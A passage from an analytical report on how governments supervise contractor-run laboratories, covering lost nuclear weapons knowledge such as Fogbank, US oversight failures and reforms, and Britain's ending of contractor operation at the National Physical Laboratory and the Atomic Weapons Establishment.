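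The argument is more worrying for a government that wants to keep its weapons, because it could lose the relevant judgement without noticing. Older interviewees remembered a voluntary halt to testing that began in 1958 and lasted about three years. Some senior staff left, and those who remained came to trust their computer programs more, although they had no way to check whether that trust was justified. When testing resumed, the laboratories found that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons.

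### Fogbank

The best-known case of lost knowledge in the weapons complex is Fogbank, a material whose composition and purpose are classified. The government has acknowledged that it is part of the W76, a warhead for the Navy's Trident missiles. American plants made Fogbank in the 1980s, then stopped. domain-b's *US forgets how to manufacture Trident missile warhead component* (2009) reports that the government demolished the old facility in the 1990s. When NNSA later decided to extend the life of the W76, it had to build a new facility at Y-12 in Tennessee.

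The agency had kept few records of how workers made the material. Many of the experienced staff had also retired after the original facility closed, according to NNSA's explanation, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published.

*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article from Los Alamos, reports that staff reconstructed the old process, but the new material did not have the right properties. They eventually found that modern methods purified one ingredient more thoroughly than the old ones had, which removed an impurity that Fogbank needed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they had not controlled it or recorded its role.

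According to GAO, NNSA spent $69 million on the production problems, and the first refurbished W76 was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. NNSA had prepared a plan to reduce this risk but had not carried it out effectively.

Some people saw the case as evidence that the weapons complex was losing its expertise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that GAO had found bad management, not a lack of technical skill. The Arms Control Association likewise blamed an unrealistic timetable, disagreements about safety and poor oversight. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* notes that supporters of new warheads had used Fogbank to argue that the government could not maintain the old ones indefinitely. It argues that the laboratories just needed to give restarting production enough attention.

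These explanations are compatible. The long gap in production created the technical problem, and better management could have left more time to solve it. But the retired workers could not have explained the impurity even if NNSA had asked them, because they had made good material without fully understanding why their process worked. Fogbank is therefore not a simple example of tacit knowledge. Continuous production would have kept yielding good material, at least until someone changed the ingredients. The restart gave the laboratory a better understanding of the material, and NNSA described the new Fogbank as at least as good as the original. NNSA finished refurbishing the W76 in December 2018.

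### The Chiles Commission

Congress had already asked in 1996 for a study of the weapons workforce. The result was the report of the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), known as the Chiles Commission after its chairman, retired admiral Henry Chiles. Its members held about 75 group discussions with more than 1,000 staff and surveyed 10,700 people, of whom 5,733 replied.

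The commission found that more than a third of the workforce was over 50, compared with about a fifth of American scientists and engineers generally. The nuclear designers were older still. GAO found a similar problem a few years later among about 10,200 workers with skills critical to maintaining the weapons:

| Group | Age | Share of group |
|---|---|---|
| Employed US scientists and engineers, late 1990s | Over 50 | Slightly over 20% |
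| Nuclear weapons workforce, late 1990s | Over 50 | Over 34% |
| Designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, late 1990s | 50 to 65 | Over 60% |
| Critically skilled weapons workers, fiscal year 2003 | Over 51 | About 37% |

Budget cuts after the Cold War had caused much of the imbalance. Managers reduced hiring and encouraged early retirement, so they lost older staff without bringing in successors. Between 1993 and 1996, the weapons divisions at Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left. Y-12 hired 60 people for weapons work and lost more than 1,200.

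Staff told the commission that they doubted the government's long-term commitment to their work and feared more cuts. They also complained that federal officials interfered too much in daily operations. The commission judged that the programme was "not in crisis" but needed action soon, because a new designer would need five or more years with senior colleagues who were approaching retirement.

The commission made 12 recommendations, several of them about passing on knowledge. It urged the department and its contractors to plan the replacement of critical staff, expand training and find new ways to judge designers' competence. It also recommended giving the contractors more freedom over pay and hiring. It proposed a small reserve of former weapons workers, similar to the military reserves, whom the laboratories could call back when needed. Some sites already used retired staff, but none had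 a plan for recalling trained people who had moved to other work, even at the same site.

Progress was slow at first. Two years later the Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2001) still reported "deep morale and personnel problems". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Preserving a Nuclear Workforce* reports that the Pentagon later asked Chiles to lead a follow-up study, which criticised every organisation involved and recommended staff exchanges between the defence and energy departments to keep the remaining talent in the field.

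### The workforce in 2026

Most of the people counted in the commission's age figures have now left. Someone who was 51 in 2003 would be 74 in 2026. A designer who was 30 at the last American test, in September 1992, would be 64, four years above the average retirement age that GAO reported for NNSA's sites in 2005. Any designer who had finished ten years of training before that test would probably be over 65. The problem has therefore changed from replacing a large group of older workers to relying on people who have never seen a full test of a weapon they designed.

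Departures still matter because training takes a long time. If recruits left at the weapons sites' 2023 rate of around 8% a year, about 66% would remain after five years and 43% after ten. A laboratory would therefore have to hire about 23 recruits to have ten fully trained designers a decade later. Designers may stay longer than other staff, but younger employees often leave sooner, so the number could be higher or lower. The recent departures from NNSA's federal staff have also removed some of the experts who oversee the sites.

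Britain has a similar gap in experience. Its last nuclear test was in November 1991, so designers at the Atomic Weapons Establishment who took part in British tests are now at about the same stage of their careers as the Americans. In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi expected the Trident warhead to be Britain's last new weapon for at least a generation. The government announced a replacement in February 2020, about 25 years after the Trident warhead entered service. By then many of the earlier warhead's developers would have reached retirement age.

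### Ways of passing the knowledge on

The most direct remedy is to appoint successors early enough to work alongside experienced staff for several years. The Chiles Commission reported that mentoring and on-the-job training had served the weapons complex well for half a century. This is reasonable evidence that the method works, but during most of that time new designers could also check their judgement against nuclear tests. Overlapping appointments are expensive because the laboratory pays two people for much of the same work. They also take up senior staff's time, and the commission doubted that there would be enough experienced people to train large numbers of recruits.

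Archives are cheaper and can outlast everyone involved. In December 1993 the board that oversees safety at defence nuclear sites recommended that the government maintain access to weapons expertise. The Department of Energy's *Rec. 93-6 Maintaining Access to Nuclear Weapons Expertise* shows that the department did not issue its plan until February 1996 and the board closed the matter in April 1999. Los Alamos now has a classified library, the National Security Research Center, with six laboratories for digitising material dating back to the Manhattan Project, according to the centre's *The Vault* (2020).

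Good records would probably have shortened the search for the cause of the Fogbank problem, but nobody could have written down the role of an impurity that nobody had noticed. Old test data can also become more useful as understanding of the physics improves. The anthropologist Gusterson (2005) describes weapons scientists reinterpreting data from the 1950s and 1960s that had been sitting in filing cabinets. Recorded interviews can add reasons that a final drawing leaves out, such as why a team rejected an alternative. They work best while interviewers still know enough to ask useful questions, and the designer's abandoned textbook suggests that even then they will miss a lot.

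Design exercises let new staff practise making choices instead of only reading about them. Los Alamos began a course for new designers in 1996, and Sandia started a two-year programme for 12 recruits in 1998. Neither had a measure of success when the commission examined them. Livermore's experiment in the 1960s shows that beginners can learn a great deal from a difficult design problem, but a paper exercise cannot prove that their judgement is sound. The commission therefore wanted Los Alamos and Livermore to check each other's work more closely. Such reviews can catch mistakes one team overlooks, though two teams that have never tested a weapon may share the same wrong assumption.

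Simulation lets scientists try many more cases than they could have tested. Simulation and experiments without a nuclear explosion have become central to maintaining the weapons. Gusterson found that, without testing, even a new epoxy in an old weapon could alarm designers who were unsure whether the weapon would still work. That caution seems healthier than the confidence some of their predecessors developed during the testing halt around 1960. Simulation programs are much better now, but users still need experiments that can prove a simulation wrong.

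New production is a stricter check, because workers have to make something and measure whether it meets its specification. The best evidence for this remedy here is the Fogbank restart, which exposed a gap in knowledge that had stayed hidden while the material sat in existing warheads, and gave new workers the chance to fix it. Occasional small batches might have revealed the problem earlier and at less cost, although nobody seems to have compared the cost of keeping the line open with the $69 million spent on the problems.

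All these remedies depend on the laboratory having real work, so that people can practise and discover their mistakes. Records and courses help a newcomer learn faster, but skills fade if nobody uses them, and staff who expect no interesting work are more likely to leave. It is harder to determine how much work is enough. The commission noted that some production techniques would rarely be needed, so even a busy plant could lose them. Laboratories also benefit financially from new projects, so they have a reason to exaggerate the risk of losing skills. A government could end up buying weapons it does not need just to keep its designers in practice, unless it can find useful work that exercises the same skills.

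## How the state supervises a laboratory it does not staff

A government that hires a contractor to run a laboratory takes advice from people it pays but does not employ, and they usually know more about the subject than the officials who oversee them. The laboratory may also gain from the advice it gives. For example, if Los Alamos advises the government to replace an old warhead, it may get the work of designing the new one.

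The problem became public in the 1980s with the X-ray laser, a proposed anti-missile weapon powered by a nuclear explosion. In December 1983 the physicist Edward Teller, a founder of Lawrence Livermore, wrote to the president's science adviser that the project was entering its engineering phase. Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons programme, thought this badly overstated the results. He drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director did not let him send it, and Woodruff resigned from his post in 1985. Few people outside the weapons laboratories knew enough to challenge Teller's claim.

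### Conflicts of interest and decisions reserved for officials

An *organisational conflict of interest* arises when a contractor's other business could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. For instance, an engineering company could help run a laboratory that recommends a new plutonium building, then bid to build it. In ordinary contracts, officials can often manage such a conflict by barring the company from the later work or separating the staff involved. *FAR Overhaul* holds FFRDCs to a stricter standard, requiring them to be free of these conflicts, act with objectivity and independence, and disclose their affairs fully to the sponsor. Gallo reports that GAO checked the Defense Department's five study and analysis centres in 2019 and found that their policies and practices followed the rules.

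The rules handle commercial interests better than dependence on the sponsor. An FFRDC gets nearly all its research money from the federal government, often through one agency, so it may lose more by annoying that agency than it would gain by favouring a company. Disclosure does not remove this interest in pleasing the agency, because the agency already knows about it.

The government also reserves some decisions for its own employees. A 1998 law defines a function as *inherently governmental* if it is so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. Under a 2011 policy letter from the White House's procurement office, such functions include using discretion to commit the government to one course of action over another. A laboratory can therefore compare three ways of disposing of plutonium and recommend one, but a federal official has to make the choice. The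 letter also directs agencies to take special care with work that is close to inherently governmental, such as drafting policy or evaluating another contractor.

An official who cannot follow the comparison may simply sign the recommendation, which satisfies the rule but gives the government little control. The sponsor therefore has to make sure, when it sets up a centre and again before each extension, that the government has expertise "available to adequately and objectively evaluate the FFRDC's work". The rule does not set a number of experts or require the sponsor to employ them itself.

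### Site offices, audits and self-assessment

Each of the Department of Energy's contractor-run laboratories has a *site office* of federal employees who oversee its daily work. They can inspect facilities, review documents and approve some of the operator's decisions. GAO and the department's inspector general also audit the laboratories. At the Office of Science's ten laboratories, experts from universities, companies and other laboratories take part in yearly reviews. Outside reviewers are probably the best check on the science, since they can spot a weak result that a contracting officer would miss, but they are harder to find for secret work.

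Since 2002 the department has moved from checking individual transactions to using *contractor assurance systems*, in which the operator looks for its own problems and shares the results with the site office. For example, federal staff check whether the laboratory's own inspections would catch a fault in a ventilation system, instead of approving every repair. This takes fewer officials, but it works only if the laboratory's information is good. The National Academy of Public Administration warned in 2013 that some of these systems were more mature than others, and that the department needed to verify that they could find problems before they occurred.

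A break-in at the Y-12 weapons plant showed the danger of supervising a contractor too loosely. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences and reached a building that stored highly enriched uranium. Some security cameras had been out of order for months. Federal officials at the site had relied heavily on the contractor's assurances and had not made sure it repaired the equipment.

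### Four reviews and two complaints

Official reviews have disagreed about whether the government supervises its contractors too much or too little. The Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government contracting for research and development* (1962), known as the Bell report after budget director David Bell, focused mostly on the risk of too little supervision. According to Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021), Bell wanted the government to keep relying on contractors but feared that their technical advice would in practice become the government's decision. He found that the government's own laboratories were losing competence, partly because contractors were competing for the same people. He proposed giving these laboratories more challenging work, their directors more authority, and their scientists better pay and more flexible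 civil-service rules.

A subcommittee of the Defense Science Board (1962) largely agreed. Congress raised federal salaries later that year and adopted the principle that they should be comparable with private pay. But the pay caps and slow hiring described earlier show that the government never fully solved the problem Bell identified.

By 1995 the main complaint was too much supervision. A task force under Robert Galvin, the former head of Motorola, argued that Congress and the Department of Energy were micromanaging the national laboratories. It proposed handing them to one or more non-profit corporations with their own trustees, so that the department would act more like a customer. It also warned the laboratories against expanding into fields that universities and companies already covered well. The department rejected the new corporations, but it cut back its internal orders and set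 up a Laboratory Operations Board to oversee reform.

But the security scandals at Los Alamos soon led Congress to seek closer attention to the weapons laboratories, and in 1999 it created NNSA as a semi-autonomous agency within the department. After the Y-12 break-in, Congress asked a panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, to examine the agency. Their 2014 *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel* said that the nuclear deterrent was sound but found serious faults in how the government managed the organisations that maintained it.

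Mies testified that political leaders had lost interest in nuclear weapons after the Cold War, and that NNSA and the department had duplicate staff and confused lines of authority (testimony reproduced in House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *DOE for the 21st Century*, 2017). He said the government and its operators had drifted from partnership into an arm's-length, sometimes adversarial relationship. The panel found that leadership at the top was weak and that there was too much bureaucracy below it. It wanted Congress to replace NNSA with an office inside the department, under a secretary with clear responsibility for it, but Congress has not done so.

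A commission ordered by Congress (Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues, 2015) reached similar conclusions about the whole laboratory system. It argued that the government should decide what a laboratory works on and the operator should decide how to do the work. It found that trust had broken down at many laboratories, though relations were generally better at those under the Office of Science. It recommended yearly operating plans that would give trusted laboratories more freedom, and a fixed fee instead of one that depends on performance. It also wanted to remove approval powers from the department's support centres, which advise the site offices.

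These complaints are compatible. Officials can check hundreds of small decisions and still know too little to judge a large one, and an official who lacks technical confidence may find it safer to ask for another form. Some of the later reviewers had experience that might have made them sympathetic to the operators. Augustine's former company then ran Sandia, and two members of the 2015 commission, Charles Elachi and Wanda Austin, were running FFRDCs at the time. But think tanks from different political sides made the same complaint in 2013, when the Heritage Foundation, the Center for American Progress and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation criticised the "hundreds" of site-office staff who regulated laboratory managers "by proxy".

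The reviews led to gradual changes. The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) describes new yearly plans at NNSA's field offices, meant to make inspections at each site more coherent. NNSA also revised its oversight directives and had peer reviewers examine how each site was governed. Glauthier and Cohon's commission counted more than 50 earlier reports that had made much the same criticisms without producing comprehensive change, and it recommended a standing body to track whether the recommendations were carried out.

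### What lapses and approvals cost

The waste drum from Los Alamos that burst in 2014 is the clearest example of an expensive lapse. Tim Murphy, who chaired the House subcommittee on oversight, put the cost at $500 million, almost nine times what the operator lost in fees, so the government bore most of it. Murphy blamed poor oversight and a failure to hold the contractor accountable. Augustine said the department's own review also found confused responsibilities and lapses of leadership, the same faults he had seen when he investigated Y-12.

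A lapse can also lead to an expensive overreaction. The 2004 shutdown of Los Alamos, partly over missing disks that turned out never to have existed, lasted seven months and, by an estimate Gallo cites, cost $370 million. The laboratory's own director ordered it, so federal micromanagement was not directly to blame, although earlier scandals had put him under pressure to show he was in control.

The cost of excessive approval is harder to estimate. In fiscal year 2014 the department had to review 1,662 LDRD projects one by one. In *Interim Report of the Commission*, Cohon, Glauthier and colleagues (2015) thought this might be too costly and suggested periodic audits or checking a sample, but they gave no dollar figure. If each review took eight hours, they would total about 13,300 hours, or a little over six years of full-time work for one person. That would cost much less than a burst drum.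 But this estimate leaves out any time scientists lose waiting weeks for permission, as well as the many other approvals the laboratories face, such as those for pay and benefits.

These examples show why it is risky to judge supervision by its paperwork alone. Preventing one accident on the scale of the 2014 accident would save enough money to pay for a great many unnecessary reviews. However, reviews of small research projects could not have prevented that accident, and experienced staff at the waste plant would probably have been more useful.

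### Renewals without a real comparison

GAO has listed the Department of Energy's contract management as a high-risk area for fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement since 1990, though it later narrowed the listing to the largest contracts and projects in NNSA and the clean-up programme. In 2025 it noted some progress but still wanted better workforce planning, project management, and monitoring of construction costs and schedules.

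GAO's findings on renewals are more fundamental, because they concern whether the department knows its contracts are the best choice. *Actions Needed to Strengthen Acquisition Planning for Management and Operating Contracts* (2016) examined all 22 of the department's M&O contracts, which cost almost $19 billion in fiscal year 2015 and covered production and clean-up sites as well as laboratories. About half of that spending was on contracts the department had awarded without competition or after receiving only one offer.

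For 16 of the 22 contracts, worth $13.9 billion that year, planners considered only whether to extend them or hold a competition for similar work. They did not ask, for example, whether a separate company could run the site's security or maintenance for less. Such support work generally made up 25% to 50% of an operator's costs, so the omission could matter even where nobody else could do the science. The department had tried splitting and combining contracts at some sites but had not fully analysed the results. It generally agreed with GAO's recommendations. In a later review of contracts from fiscal years 2017 to 2022, GAO again told the department to improve how it learned from earlier contracts.

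GAO's *The Department of Energy Needs Better Procedures for Selecting a Contractor* (1981) found that the department had extended the Argonne contract after doing little to find out whether competition was possible or would help. Similarly, NASA's inspector general found in 2009 that the agency had not done the required assessment of possible competitors for running the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, so it could not tell whether it was getting the best value.

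Yearly evaluations do not always give the state enough information to supervise its laboratories. GAO reviewed the evaluations for 21 operating contracts and found that they included little detail on costs and were of limited use in deciding whether to extend a contract, Exchange Monitor reports. The Defense Department's central research office was not guaranteed access to yearly performance data on the department's ten FFRDCs and received only the fuller reviews done at least every five years. The Department of Homeland Security relied on user surveys without considering the risks of incomplete responses.

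The department has a reasonable defence, since competitions are expensive. In 2009 it estimated that each took about 18 months of staff time and cost a bidder $3 million to $5 million. It also said that new operators had mostly not outperformed the old ones. These are reasons to avoid frequent competitions, but not to avoid comparing alternatives on paper, which would cost much less and which the FFRDC rules already require before each extension.

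### Fewer approvals and fewer supervisors

The most recent reforms mostly reduce supervision. An internal NNSA review under Ho and Tilden (2024) examined how the agency worked with its laboratories and plants. According to Exchange Monitor, the review found that paying operators a yearly fee for meeting a list of milestones could put their profit in conflict with national security. An operator might put an easy milestone ahead of a more important task that was not on the list. The review proposed five-year contracts, extendable by five years at a time for good performance, to give operators more reason to think about the long term.

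In August 2026 the Department of Energy revised operating directives for its laboratories and ended its approval of individual LDRD projects, much as the 2015 commission had suggested. The new procurement text still requires expertise to be available.

That duty has become harder to meet, because NNSA and the clean-up office at Los Alamos have lost many of their federal staff. Reducing approvals makes sense if the remaining officials can concentrate on the most dangerous or expensive work. But if the people who understood that work have left, the government may end up relying on the operator's word, as it did at Y-12. It is too early to tell which is happening, because most of these changes are less than two years old.

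### When an administration dislikes a finding

Supporters of contractor operation often claim that it gives the government more independent advice. A Department of Energy (2009) policy lists an "independent perspective" among the reasons for using an FFRDC. The contract offers some protection. A president cannot directly dismiss a laboratory's scientists the way the government dismissed NNSA's own employees in February 2025, and a university operator has a reputation to defend. But the sponsor still controls most of the laboratory's money and can affect what it publishes.

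Control over publication is the least visible way to apply pressure. In August 2018 an engineer at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory presented a study of linking the eastern and western US power grids. It suggested that better connections would save money and reduce the use of coal, which the Trump administration wanted to support. According to the journalist Peter Fairley, department officials objected and the full results stayed unpublished. The laboratory released a paper on the study in October 2020, two months after Fairley's report. The contract did not prevent the delay, and outside publicity may have helped end it.

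Weapons laboratories can also restrict publication through classification. In 2013 James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, published an article that argued for abolishing nuclear weapons. The laboratory had cleared it as unclassified, but after congressional staff asked about it, the laboratory declared that it contained classified information. Doyle lost his job in 2014. The laboratory attributed this to budget cuts, while Doyle believed it was retaliation. Abolition was also the long-term goal of the administration then in office, so pressure on a laboratory can come from outside the White House.

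A sponsor can also press for a new director. Alvin Weinberg worked for Union Carbide, which operated Oak Ridge, but he still lost his post as the laboratory's director in 1973 after years of disagreement with the Atomic Energy Commission and its allies in Congress over reactor safety and which reactors to develop. Modern operating contracts usually name the director among the *key personnel* whom the operator cannot replace without the government's consent. An operator that wants its contract extended also has reason to avoid a director whom the sponsor distrusts.

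The budget is the state's most powerful means of control, because it can threaten the whole institution. In December 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, announced that the National Science Foundation would break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, which he called a major source of "climate alarmism". A consortium of universities runs the centre, an FFRDC that spent $177 million of federal research money in fiscal year 2024. Vought openly linked the centre's future to the administration's view of its subject. The motive is less clear at the renewable energy laboratory, where the layoffs of 2025 and 2026 followed wider cuts and changes in energy policy. An administration is entitled to fund less solar research, and a budget cut alone does not show whether it also wanted to punish a finding.

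The performance fee probably gives officials less influence over research findings. It is small compared with the budget, and officials have to justify it against goals set in advance. However, those goals include responding to the sponsor's priorities, and an operator may become cautious without being threatened.

Legal protection for scientists is uneven. Whistleblower rules protect contractor employees who report lawbreaking, danger or serious waste, but not those who merely produce an unwelcome forecast of, say, electricity prices. An executive order of May 2025 on scientific standards directed agencies to hold contractors to its rules as though they were federal employees, and put political appointees in charge of investigating violations. Congress has given much stronger protection to the directors of the weapons laboratories. A law from the late 1990s forbids anyone, including the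 president's representatives, to stop them from giving the president or Congress their professional views on the safety and reliability of nuclear weapons, or to punish them for doing so. The protection covers only that subject, and the directors of the civilian laboratories have no equivalent.

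## Contractor operation tried and ended in Britain

Britain introduced contractor operation at some of its state laboratories in the 1990s, while selling others. It has since ended the arrangement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the country's measurement standards, the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes its nuclear warheads, and the National Nuclear Laboratory. The state now owns the companies that run all three.

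### Why governments reviewed their laboratories

Conservative governments of the 1980s and 1990s wanted a smaller public sector and thought that laboratories would serve their customers better outside it. In an early case, the Hydraulics Research Station became an independent non-profit company in 1982, according to Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament. After 1988 the government turned many laboratories into *executive agencies*, which remained part of a department but had their own targets and earned most of their income from customers.

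From 1991 departments also began asking whether they needed to own laboratories at all. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Research Institutes and 'Prior Options'* (1996) sets out the five questions in these "prior options" reviews:

- Does anyone need the function?
- Must the public sector be responsible for it?
- Must the public sector carry it out itself?
- Could the laboratory merge or share resources with another body?
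- How should the state manage whatever it keeps?

A "no" to the first question led towards abolition, and a "no" to the second towards a sale. Contractor operation was a possible answer to the third, for work that the state had to pay for but its own staff did not have to do.

Michael Heseltine, the minister for trade and industry, said in April 1994 that his department's laboratories faced competition and had less government work, and that as part of a department they could not freely raise capital or look for new customers (Hansard (1994)). He therefore planned to sell the National Engineering Laboratory and make the Laboratory of the Government Chemist an independent non-profit company. NPL was harder to sell because the department was still its dominant customer, so he chose a management contractor to restructure it on a smaller budget. He thought NPL might later be ready for private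 ownership.

In the same year a government team examined about 50 civil laboratories with some 31,000 staff. It concluded that most were doing work unsuitable for privatisation, were not in good enough shape to be sold, or both. The government ordered another round of reviews anyway, with the aim of "limiting public sector capacity to the minimum necessary". An official list in Hansard (1999) includes these transfers to the private sector:

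| Laboratory | Date | Owner in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| National Engineering Laboratory | November 1995 | TUV Product Service and Siemens |
| Transport Research Laboratory | March 1996 | A foundation that included its former managers |
| Laboratory of the Government Chemist (LGC) | April 1996 | LGC (Teddington) Ltd |
| Atomic Energy Authority's commercial arm | September 1996 | AEA Technology plc |
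| Building Research Establishment | March 1997 | A foundation that included its former managers |
| Agricultural Development Advisory Service | April 1997 | ADAS Consulting Ltd |

Scientists objected most strongly to reviews of the institutes that did basic research. A department cannot specify a discovery in a contract the way it can specify a testing service, and a research team takes years to rebuild once it has broken up. Many of these institutes already faced regular reviews, and the agricultural research council had closed 11 since 1984. The Royal Society (1996) complained that repeatedly questioning whether laboratories should exist made them less efficient. Giles Shaw, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, told Parliament that the government had kept the review teams' reports secret and damaged morale (Hansard (1997)). In January 1997 ministers decided to leave almost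 all the research councils' institutes as they were.

The think tank CentreForum later compared seven privatised laboratories with seven that the government still ran. According to Research Professional News' *Time to consider privatising research labs, argues report* (2011), CentreForum concluded that private ownership or operation gave better value because managers could decide faster and raise capital. Its best example was LGC, which grew from 270 staff to more than 1,400, according to Maxwell-Jackson, who wrote the report. But turnover had fallen significantly at two of the privatised non-profit bodies, and all seven government-run laboratories had met their financial targets.

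The comparison is weak evidence for selling more laboratories. Ministers had tended to sell those with commercial customers, which were more likely to grow under any owner. Maxwell-Jackson had also been a partner at KPMG, which advised Heseltine on his review, and the scientists' union Prospect questioned the report's neutrality.

### The National Physical Laboratory under Serco

Five consortia bid to run NPL, and Serco, an outsourcing company, won with AEA Technology and Loughborough University as subcontractors. Ministers said Serco offered better value than either its nearest rival or keeping NPL as an agency (Hansard (1995)). The contract ran for five years from 1 October 1995. Nearly all the staff transferred to Serco, which operated the laboratory through a subsidiary, NPL Management Ltd. Serco bought some of the assets and leased the rest, along with the buildings.

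Serco received no fee for running the laboratory (Hansard (1996)). The department commissioned research at rates it had negotiated before awarding the contract, and made a single payment of £1.55 million for start-up costs. Serco therefore had to make its profit by doing the work for less than the agreed price or by finding other customers. This gave it a stronger reason to economise than an American operator has when the government reimburses its costs. It also gave Serco a reason to neglect anything the department could not easily measure, such as skills that might be needed in ten years. The contract required NPL to remain one of the world's leading measurement laboratories, and the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering agreed to advise the minister on whether it did. The department could end the contract early without penalty.

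The most useful evaluation is Whelan's *Management of scientific institutions NPL 1995–98* (2000). Whelan interviewed staff three years after the change and also looked at how industry and other research groups saw the laboratory. He found significant savings on research programmes and on running the site. Freer recruitment had brought in younger scientists. The quality of the science and NPL's international standing had not suffered, and staff had not become significantly less motivated. However, the laboratory's culture had changed little, and it was still not responsive enough to customers. The finding on quality is less reassuring than the finding on costs, because three years is too short to tell whether a laboratory is using up skills it built under its previous management.

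*Successful contractorisation* (Wallard, 2001), NPL's own account, reports that lower costs and a reorganisation allowed the laboratory to employ some 150 more scientists, an increase of about 20%. That implies a starting total of about 750 scientists, but Times Higher Education put NPL's entire staff at 700 shortly before 1998, and Serco's *Re Contract* (2003) counted more than 600 staff, including 450 scientists. The number of scientists may well have grown, but probably by less than Wallard reports.

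The laboratory's income rose from £42 million a year in the late 1990s to £50 million in 2002, partly because of inflation. Serco won a new contract worth about £500 million over ten years from April 2004. CentreForum found that income from non-government customers then grew by 16% a year.

### The failed buildings contract

NPL's new buildings went much worse than its research. In July 1998 the department signed a separate 25-year private finance contract with Laser, a company owned by Serco and the construction group John Laing. Laser would borrow the money, build more than 400 laboratories for about £96 million, and receive £11.5 million a year from the department, rising with inflation. The National Audit Office's *The Termination of the PFI Contract for the National Physical Laboratory* (2006) explains how the contract failed.

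Some laboratories needed extremely stable temperatures or almost no low-frequency noise, and Laing's designs could not meet these requirements. The department's experts had doubts before the contract was signed, but officials did not make Laser prove that the design would work. They later avoided imposing a solution because they wanted responsibility for the design to stay with the companies. Laser also paid its builder mainly for progress with construction rather than for laboratories that met the specification. By autumn 2001 it had paid £76 million of an £82 million fixed price, although the builder had finished only nine of the 16 modules.

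The department and Laser ended the contract in December 2004. The department paid £75 million for Laser's interest in the buildings, and the private companies and their lenders lost at least £100 million. By then the department had spent about £122 million on buildings valued at £85 million, and it expected to spend up to £18 million more to complete them.

The auditors credited the department with limiting its losses. It had kept a team with detailed knowledge of NPL and the contract, and scientists could keep working in the old buildings, so the department did not have to accept bad terms to keep the laboratory open. But this expertise had not prevented the failure, because officials who suspected a design fault chose not to act on it.

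### Why the government took the laboratory back

In November 2012 the science minister, David Willetts, decided not to extend Serco's contract. He did not accuse Serco of poor performance and described NPL as one of the top three measurement institutes in the world. In *Future operation of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL)*, Willetts (2012) said he wanted universities to invest in the laboratory and that they would need a long-term stake, which a time-limited contract could not give them. He also wanted more fundamental research, closer links with business and better use of spare space on the site.

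NPL gave a similar explanation in Professional Engineering's *NPL to return to government management*, saying that contractor operation had worked well but that repeated contracting did not create long-term stability. In *National Physical Laboratory contract extension* (2014), Serco said it was disappointed by the decision and proud of its record.

Willetts chose the universities of Strathclyde and Surrey in July 2014 as partners to help lead the laboratory and develop its scientific strategy. The department took ownership of NPL Management Ltd at the start of 2015. Staff kept the same employer, and NPL expected most of them to notice little change in their daily work.

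The partnership led to a postgraduate institute, where more than 300 students had completed doctorates by 2025, according to NPL (2026). NPL has also kept winning government work in new fields, including a £10.5 million contract for a Centre for AI Measurement, listed in Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). Nobody seems to have repeated Whelan's study since the return to public ownership, so it is hard to say whether the science is better than it would have been under Serco. State ownership has also brought back the old problem of public-sector pay, which an article from the Foundation for Science and Technology describes as particularly relevant to laboratories like NPL.

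### The Atomic Weapons Establishment

AWE is a factory as well as a laboratory. It employed more than 6,500 people in 2023, according to the Campaign for Science and Engineering's briefing *Unlocking the potential of PSREs* (2023). A 1991 law let the Ministry of Defence hand AWE's operation to a contractor, and Hunting-BRAE, a consortium led by an engineering company, ran it from 1993.

In 1999 the ministry chose a new consortium, AWE Management Ltd, whose contract was eventually due to run until 2025. Its first shareholders were the American defence company Lockheed Martin, Serco and the state-owned British Nuclear Fuels. By 2020 Lockheed Martin held 51%, and Serco and the engineering company Jacobs held 24.5% each, according to RUSI's *No Go for GOCO*. The consortium managed a second company, AWE plc, which employed the staff.

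The consortium had a mixed safety record. In 2010 a fire in an explosives building injured a worker, and a court fined AWE plc £200,000. Corrosion in structural steel halted work in a uranium building in 2012. In 2018 a court fined the company a further £1 million over an electrical accident. These incidents were much less serious than the release from the Los Alamos waste drum, but they occurred at sites that handle plutonium and high explosives.

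Construction was a more expensive problem. Mensa, a new building for assembling and dismantling warheads, was meant to cost £734 million. By early 2020 the estimate was £1.8 billion and the project was more than six years late. Builders had started before the design was mature, and the ministry carried most of the financial risk. The ministry shares the blame with the consortium, because it had approved the project and agreed the terms.

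The contract nevertheless remained profitable. Serco expected it to contribute about £17 million to its profit in 2020. If the other shareholders earned in proportion, the consortium would have made about £70 million that year, or about 7% of the roughly £1 billion annual cost of running the establishment. The maximum fee at Los Alamos under its profit-making consortium was about 3.6% of the budget, though the two figures use different measures of profit and are only roughly comparable. Staff did less well, as AWE closed its final-salary pension scheme in 2017 despite strikes by members of the union Unite.

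### AWE's return to the ministry

The ministry began considering public ownership in 2019, according to Exchange Monitor's *U.K. Nationalizing Operations of its Nuclear Weapons Complex*, and announced its decision in November 2020. DW's *UK to retake direct control of nuclear warheads site* reports that the ministry said removing the "current commercial arrangements" would make its management of the deterrent more agile. It also expected to be better able to invest in technology, according to Civil Service World's *Government brings nuclear warheads in house to enable investment in technology* (2020). When the transfer took effect on 1 July 2021, the Ministry of Defence also cited a stronger relationship with AWE and value for money in *AWE plc transferred to the MOD*. These reasons are so general that it is hard to tell how much the delays, the profits or the safety record influenced the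 decision.

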